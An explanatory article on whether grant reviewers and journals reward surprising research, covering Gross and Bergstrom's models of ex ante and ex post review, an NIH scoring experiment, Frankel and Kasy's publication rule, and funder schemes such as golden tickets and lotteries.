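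Engineers needed both calibration and precision in 1977, when the United States launched NTS-2, a test satellite for what became the Global Positioning System. General relativity predicted that its atomic clock would run fast by 446.5 parts in a trillion, or about 39 microseconds a day. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so an uncorrected clock would soon have been useless for navigation. Some people doubted that the correction was necessary. The engineers installed a device to make the correction but left it off for the first 20 days while they measured the clock. The clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, within 1% of the prediction, and they switched the correction on.

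## Do grant reviewers and journals reward surprise?

Most funders ask scientists in the field to rate proposals, then fund the ones with the best ratings, and they rarely calculate the value of an experiment. Journals ask the same scientists to judge finished papers. Unlike grant reviewers, journal reviewers can see how the experiment turned out, so the two groups may favour different research. Economists call review before the results are known "ex ante" and review afterwards "ex post".

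### Whose probabilities, and whose beliefs?

Gross and Bergstrom worked out how this difference affects which questions scientists choose to study. They value an experiment by how much it should shift beliefs, averaged over its possible results. This measure is like expected information gain, except that it can combine one person's probabilities with another person's beliefs.

| Who is judging the experiment | Whose probabilities count | Whose beliefs should shift |
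|---|---|---|
| An investigator who is merely curious | Her own | Her own |
| An investigator who wants to publish | Her own | Her peers' |
| A grant reviewer who wants to learn | The reviewer's | The reviewer's |
| A grant reviewer who cares about the field | The reviewer's | Other scientists' |

Their example is a test that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Suppose 70% of the scientists in the field are practically certain there is none, and the other 30% are practically certain there is. Scientists who have to change their minds value the result at 1, and the rest value it at 0.

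- The curious investigator values the test at 0, because she is sure it will tell her what she already believes.
- An investigator who wants to publish and believes there is no life expects to convert 30% of her peers, so the test is worth 0.3 to her. If she believes there is life, it is worth 0.7.
- Grant reviewers who want to learn something themselves all value the test at 0.
- Among reviewers who care about the field, 70% expect a value of 0.3 and 30% expect 0.7. The average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

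The average investigator who wants to publish would also value the test at 0.42. But an investigator who believes in life on Mars can pick this question because she values it at 0.7, whereas her grant application gets the panel's average.

Most disagreements are milder than this, and most tests are less decisive. In the invented figures for Barry Marshall's experiment on himself, Marshall gives his hypothesis an 80% chance and his peers give it 20%. If he falls ill, his peers' probability rises to 69%, and if he stays well it falls to 3%. The Brier score squares each shift, giving 0.24 for illness and 0.03 for continued health. Marshall puts his chance of falling ill at 74%, and his peers put it at 26%.

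- Value to Marshall, who wants to publish: 0.74 × 0.24 + 0.26 × 0.03 ≈ 0.19
- Value to his peers, reviewing his grant application: 0.26 × 0.24 + 0.74 × 0.03 ≈ 0.085

The next table repeats the sum for peers with other priors.

| Peers' prior for Marshall's hypothesis | Value to Marshall | Value to grant reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.085 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.035 |
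| 1% | 0.004 | 0.0007 |

Grant reviewers like the experiment best when they think the question is open, whereas Marshall likes it best when his peers doubt him but could still change their minds. If his peers are 99% sure he is wrong, they will attribute his illness to chance, and he gains almost nothing by surprising them. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that this may be why research on a question stops once a field considers it mostly settled. Marshall's own confidence has no effect on the last column, so it can't help his application unless he shows the reviewers the evidence behind it.

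When reviewers disagree with one another, their ratings of a proposal will vary greatly depending on whose learning they consider. For example, a proposal might offer a decisive test of a claim that the field, on average, gives even odds of being true.

| Beliefs in the field | Value if reviewers consider their own learning | Value if they consider the field's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the claim 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
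| Half give it 90%, half give it 10% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Half are certain it is true, half that it is false | 0 | 0.50 |

Gross and Bergstrom prove that this pattern holds for any decisive experiment. Reviewers who judge a proposal by how much they expect to learn themselves will leave a controversy unresolved, because each expects to be proved right. Funders seldom tell reviewers which standard to use. Gross and Bergstrom suspect that reviewers from outside a specialty tend to judge by their own learning because they don't know who believes what, and that panel discussions help by revealing the disagreement.

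The model treats all questions as equally important and leaves out competition for grants. It also assumes that everyone agrees on how to interpret each result, although Gross and Bergstrom accept that in a heated dispute reviewers may favour work that supports their own side. It predicts which questions scientists will choose but doesn't establish which choice is better for science. Some survey evidence fits the model. Among scientists who had received quick grants for COVID-19 research from a private programme called Fast Grants, 44% said that with steady, unconditional funding they would pursue hypotheses that others thought unlikely.

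Gross and Bergstrom expect Registered Reports, which are also reviewed before the results are known, to discourage bets against prevailing opinion for the same reason grant review does. Predictions in Registered Reports often fail, which is consistent with this, because reviewers who like open questions will approve predictions that could go either way.

### Surprise, disagreement and risk

Funders often complain that the proposals they receive are too cautious, and ask for "risky" ones. They could mean several things by this.

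- A project is risky if there is a good chance that it will produce nothing of value.
- A project is disputed if reviewers give its possible results different probabilities or put different values on them.
- A result is surprising if people had thought it improbable.

People disagree about what the Mars test will find, but the test isn't risky, because it is bound to give an answer. A trial of a drug that everyone gives a 5% chance of working is risky even though nobody disputes the odds, and its most likely result, failure, would surprise nobody. Reviewers can judge risk and disagreement in advance, but they can't tell whether a result is surprising until they see it.

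Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, break risk down into uncertainty about what a project might find, how probable each finding is, and how valuable it would be. Their main example is IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole that detects neutrinos, nearly massless particles from space, by the light they cause in deep ice. When physicists proposed it in the late 1980s, they thought bubble-free ice began about 500 metres down, but it began about 1,000 metres deeper. The instruments they had put in the shallow ice turned out to be the world's most sensitive detector of exploding stars. A reviewer who asked only whether the original plan would work would have missed this possibility.

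Franzoni and Stephan also point out that persisting with an old idea can be the riskier choice. James Allison kept developing an antibody that frees the immune system to attack cancer when most clinicians doubted the approach. The antibody became an approved drug in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

Disagreement between experts makes people uneasy in a way that ordinary risk does not. People would rather draw a marble from an urn they know is half red and half black than from an urn that one expert says is all red and another says is all black. The odds are the same for someone who trusts both experts equally. But a draw from the disputed urn shows which expert is right, while a draw from the other shows nothing new about its contents, so a funder who wants to learn should prefer the disputed urn.

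### Would scientists fund disputed proposals?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life science research, ranks proposals mainly by their average score. Reviewers score each proposal from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). An average hides disagreement, because a proposal with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 ranks the same as one with 1, 1, 5 and 5.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would use the hidden information if they had it. They emailed 6,678 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants, and 563 completed one of two experiments. In one, 313 researchers each ranked four sets of four proposals. The titles and summaries came from real grants, but Carson and colleagues assigned the scores at random. Participants saw 30 reviewers' scores for each proposal, along with the average and the spread.

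For the participants, a variance 1 point higher made up for an average score 0.1 points lower. A proposal scored 9, 9, 5 and 5 has a variance of 4, so they would have rated it about as highly as one that every reviewer scored 7.4. The preference was modest: a rise of one standard deviation in the average increased a proposal's chance of being picked by 18 percentage points, while the same rise in variance increased it by 1.8 points. Participants whose own research was close to the topic cared more about variance, and those whose research was far from it hardly cared at all. Participants gave no extra credit when the scores split into two opposing camps, as scores for the Mars test would.

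In the other experiment, 250 researchers chose four proposals out of ten, then had to drop one because of a budget cut. The one they dropped tended to be more disputed than those they kept. When the budget grew instead, they did not favour disputed proposals for the extra place. Budget cuts seem to hurt disputed proposals more than budget increases help them.

Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of scores, three of them from earlier studies. Counting variance as the participants did would have changed 4% to 6% of the funding decisions on average, or about 10% using only the preferences of the participants closest to the topic. In one set, it would have changed up to 20%. NIH distributes more than $30 billion a year, so changing even a few per cent of its decisions could redirect a lot of money.

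Only 9% of the researchers the study reached took part, and nobody was spending real money. Scores can also differ because a proposal is badly written, or because reviewers disagree about its importance rather than its probable result. The study also doesn't show that disputed proposals lead to better science. Testing that would require individual reviewers' scores for funded projects, which NIH does not give to researchers.

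### Why scientists play safe

Scientists may avoid a risky project even when they could get funding for it. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that this happens because other scientists can see a colleague's results but not how hard she worked or how much risk she took.

In their example, a scientist chooses her effort e and her project's risk r, each between 0 and 1. The probability that she gets a publishable result is e × (1 − r), and the average value of such a result is r. Her expected output is therefore

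output = e × r × (1 − r)

A scientist's output is highest, at 0.25, when she works as hard as she can on a project with a risk of one half. If the scientific community rewarded everybody equally, she would have no reason to work hard, so it has to reward people who publish. But someone with nothing to publish may have been either bold or lazy, so a reward for publishing discourages risk as well as idleness. The community could make up for this by giving enormous rewards for the greatest discoveries, but then scientists' livelihoods would depend heavily on luck, which they dislike. When the community chooses the rewards that suit its members best, output is 0.203, about a fifth below the maximum.

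If the scientific community could observe effort, the problem would disappear, because it could reward everyone who worked hard, whatever they found. That would be unpopular, though, and Bergstrom told the journalist George Musser that he doesn't want anybody "counting face time" (Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*).

The model assumes that all scientists are alike and that each has only one project, whereas a real career can include both safe and risky work. It doesn't apply to huge collaborations such as those in particle physics, where colleagues can see who is working. It also assumes riskier projects lead to more valuable results when they succeed. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry says this belief is widespread but he is not sure it is true.

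In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) uses simulations to show how caution could spread without anyone choosing it. In her simulations, labs that win more credit have more influence on the next generation, so risky work dies out unless its successes earn much more credit than safe ones. Raising the rewards for risky successes would help, but she asks how anyone would identify which work had been risky.

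Job security also seems to matter. Musser describes a study of 13,000 US faculty members in which those in fields such as mathematics and economics published less after getting a permanent post. Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, says this was because they had branched out and were taking more risks. Another study by Wang's group found that just over 7% of papers by people established in a discipline were among the 5% most cited, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. This seems to conflict with Shi and Evans's finding that papers by outsiders were more often hits.

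Severe job insecurity can lead researchers to take more risks rather than fewer. Bergstrom used to advise his students to play it safe, but one of them told him that the academic job market was now so hard that taking risks made sense.

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* also suggests that Registered Reports could make risky work more attractive, because a scientist whose prediction fails still gets a publication. But they can also make it harder for her to pursue a result her peers think unlikely.

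### Which results should a journal publish?

Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, make a case for publishing surprising results. If readers had unlimited attention, journals should publish everything. Because attention is limited, they suggest that a journal should publish a study only if it would improve some decision enough to justify the attention it takes up.

Suppose readers' best guess for the size of an effect is 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study estimates the effect as X with a standard error of S. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, readers' new best guess is X/(1 + S²). The three studies below are equally significant by the usual statistical test because each estimate is four times its standard error.

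| Estimate | Standard error | Readers' new best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.4 |

The study with an estimate of 0.4 is precise, but its result is close to what readers expected, and the one with an estimate of 40 is so noisy that they barely believe it. The study in between changes their beliefs most. A journal that follows Frankel and Kasy's rule would therefore reward surprise in the Bayesian sense of a change in belief, and it would not publish an extreme result from a noisy study.

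Under this rule, the journal compares results with what readers expected, not with zero effect. A study that finds no effect is worth publishing if everyone had expected a large one. If the only decision is whether to launch a programme, and nobody would launch it without new evidence, the journal should publish only studies favourable enough to justify launching it.

Publishing selectively makes the published record misleading. Suppose the true effect is 1, each study's standard error is 1, and journals publish only estimates at least 1.96 away from zero. Then about 17% of studies get published, and their average estimate is about 2.5 times the true effect. Frankel and Kasy prove that the usual statistical methods stay valid only if journals ignore the results when deciding what to publish, as they do with Registered Reports. So a journal has to choose between publishing results that help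 people make decisions now and keeping a record that readers can take at face value. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Frankel said that reformers should be careful, because if someone has to choose which studies get attention, picking the surprising ones has a benefit.

In Frankel and Kasy's simplest model, a journal has no reason to publish a null result, meaning one that leaves the decision unchanged. When the model includes later studies, precise null results become worth publishing because they stop people from overreacting to the next noisy estimate.

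In *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, Abadie (2020) goes further and argues that non-significant results can be more informative than significant ones. Economists often have huge data sets and rarely have reason to think an effect is exactly zero. If they give a large study a 95% chance of finding a significant effect, a significant result has a surprisal of 0.07 bits and a non-significant one 4.3 bits, so they learn more if their prediction fails.

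Journals don't seem to work this way. Abadie says that non-significant results are "notoriously hard to publish". Frankel and Kasy cite Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), who followed 221 social science experiments from one programme, including unpublished ones. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the gap in publication therefore comes from researchers who expect rejection or lose interest, and never write up their null results.

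Journals can prefer significant results without preferring surprising ones. In ordinary psychology papers, 96% of first hypotheses were supported, so those journals mostly published successful predictions. Gross and Bergstrom's account of journal review fits the most prestigious journals best, since they can demand that a paper change minds. At other journals, a researcher may do better with an expected, statistically significant result than with a surprising null result.

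### What funders have tried

Some funders have set up separate programmes for risky research. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, describe NIH's Pioneer Awards, which go to about seven scientists a year and give each of them $700,000 annually for five years. Only about 5% of applicants succeed, and the awards use about 0.15% of the money NIH spends on outside research. Stephan and Franzoni found no clear evidence that such programmes lead to riskier work.

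Some funding programmes are meant to reward risk but leave the decision to reviewers who may dislike it. The European Research Council exists to fund high-risk work, yet a study of its early-career grants found that applicants who had often combined ideas in new ways were less likely to get one. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) begins with the struggles of Katalin Karikó, whose early work on messenger RNA led to COVID-19 vaccines.

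Another idea, the golden ticket, lets each reviewer choose one proposal that will be funded whatever the other reviewers think. It favors proposals that divide reviewers, or at least those that one reviewer strongly believes in. The case for it is that a proposal's critics tend to have more influence than its supporters. In an experiment that Stephan and Franzoni describe, reviewers lowered their scores after learning that a colleague had scored a proposal lower, but did not raise them after learning of a higher score. Carson and colleagues cite a study in which a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%. In their own study, participants who saw all the scores but did not discuss them gave good and bad scores about equal weight, so the problem may lie in how panels reach agreement.

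The Villum Foundation in Denmark and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany have both used golden tickets. About half of the proposals that won a ticket at Villum, and all of those that won one at Volkswagen, would have been rejected on their scores alone. This shows that the tickets change who gets money, but it doesn't show that they lead to better research. Villum also hid applicants' names from reviewers, which makes the effect of the tickets hard to isolate.

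Other funders use a partial lottery, in which reviewers accept the best proposals, reject the worst and leave the middle group to chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation has used one for postdoctoral grants. A lottery doesn't reward surprise, disagreement or risk. Stephan and Franzoni argue that it should still help disputed proposals, because their high and low scores average out, which puts them in the middle group, where a panel looking for consensus would probably reject them. But the lottery gives the same help to proposals that every reviewer considered mediocre.

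Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied a German programme that held its lottery before peer review, so only the winners went through review. They found that this approach was associated with a larger share of women and lower estimated costs. These are good reasons to consider a lottery, but they don't show whether it leads to more surprising research.

Stephan and Franzoni would keep peer review but change what reviewers score. Reviewers would separately estimate the value and probability of each possible finding, including findings outside the project's main aim, and a formula would combine the estimates. A project worth 9 with a 30% chance of success would score 2.7, just ahead of the 2.4 for a project worth 3 with an 80% chance. This would stop penalizing projects for being risky without favoring them for it. Knuteson instead proposes scoring applications by expected information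 gain, so a result that everyone expects would earn almost nothing, however valuable. No funder had used Stephan and Franzoni's method when they wrote.

Bergstrom would rather agencies funded people, let them follow their interests and judged the work afterwards. Of all these schemes, this would reward surprise most directly, because reviewers would know the results. The best evidence for something like it comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder that gives scientists long grants and doesn't demand early results. Stephan and Franzoni cite a comparison in which its scientists worked on more novel topics than similar scientists funded by NIH and produced more hits, but also more flops. The difference may come from whom the institute chose rather than how it treated them. A funder that judges people by their results also has to decide what to do about the flops, since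 it can't easily tell a scientist whose bold project failed from one who did very little.
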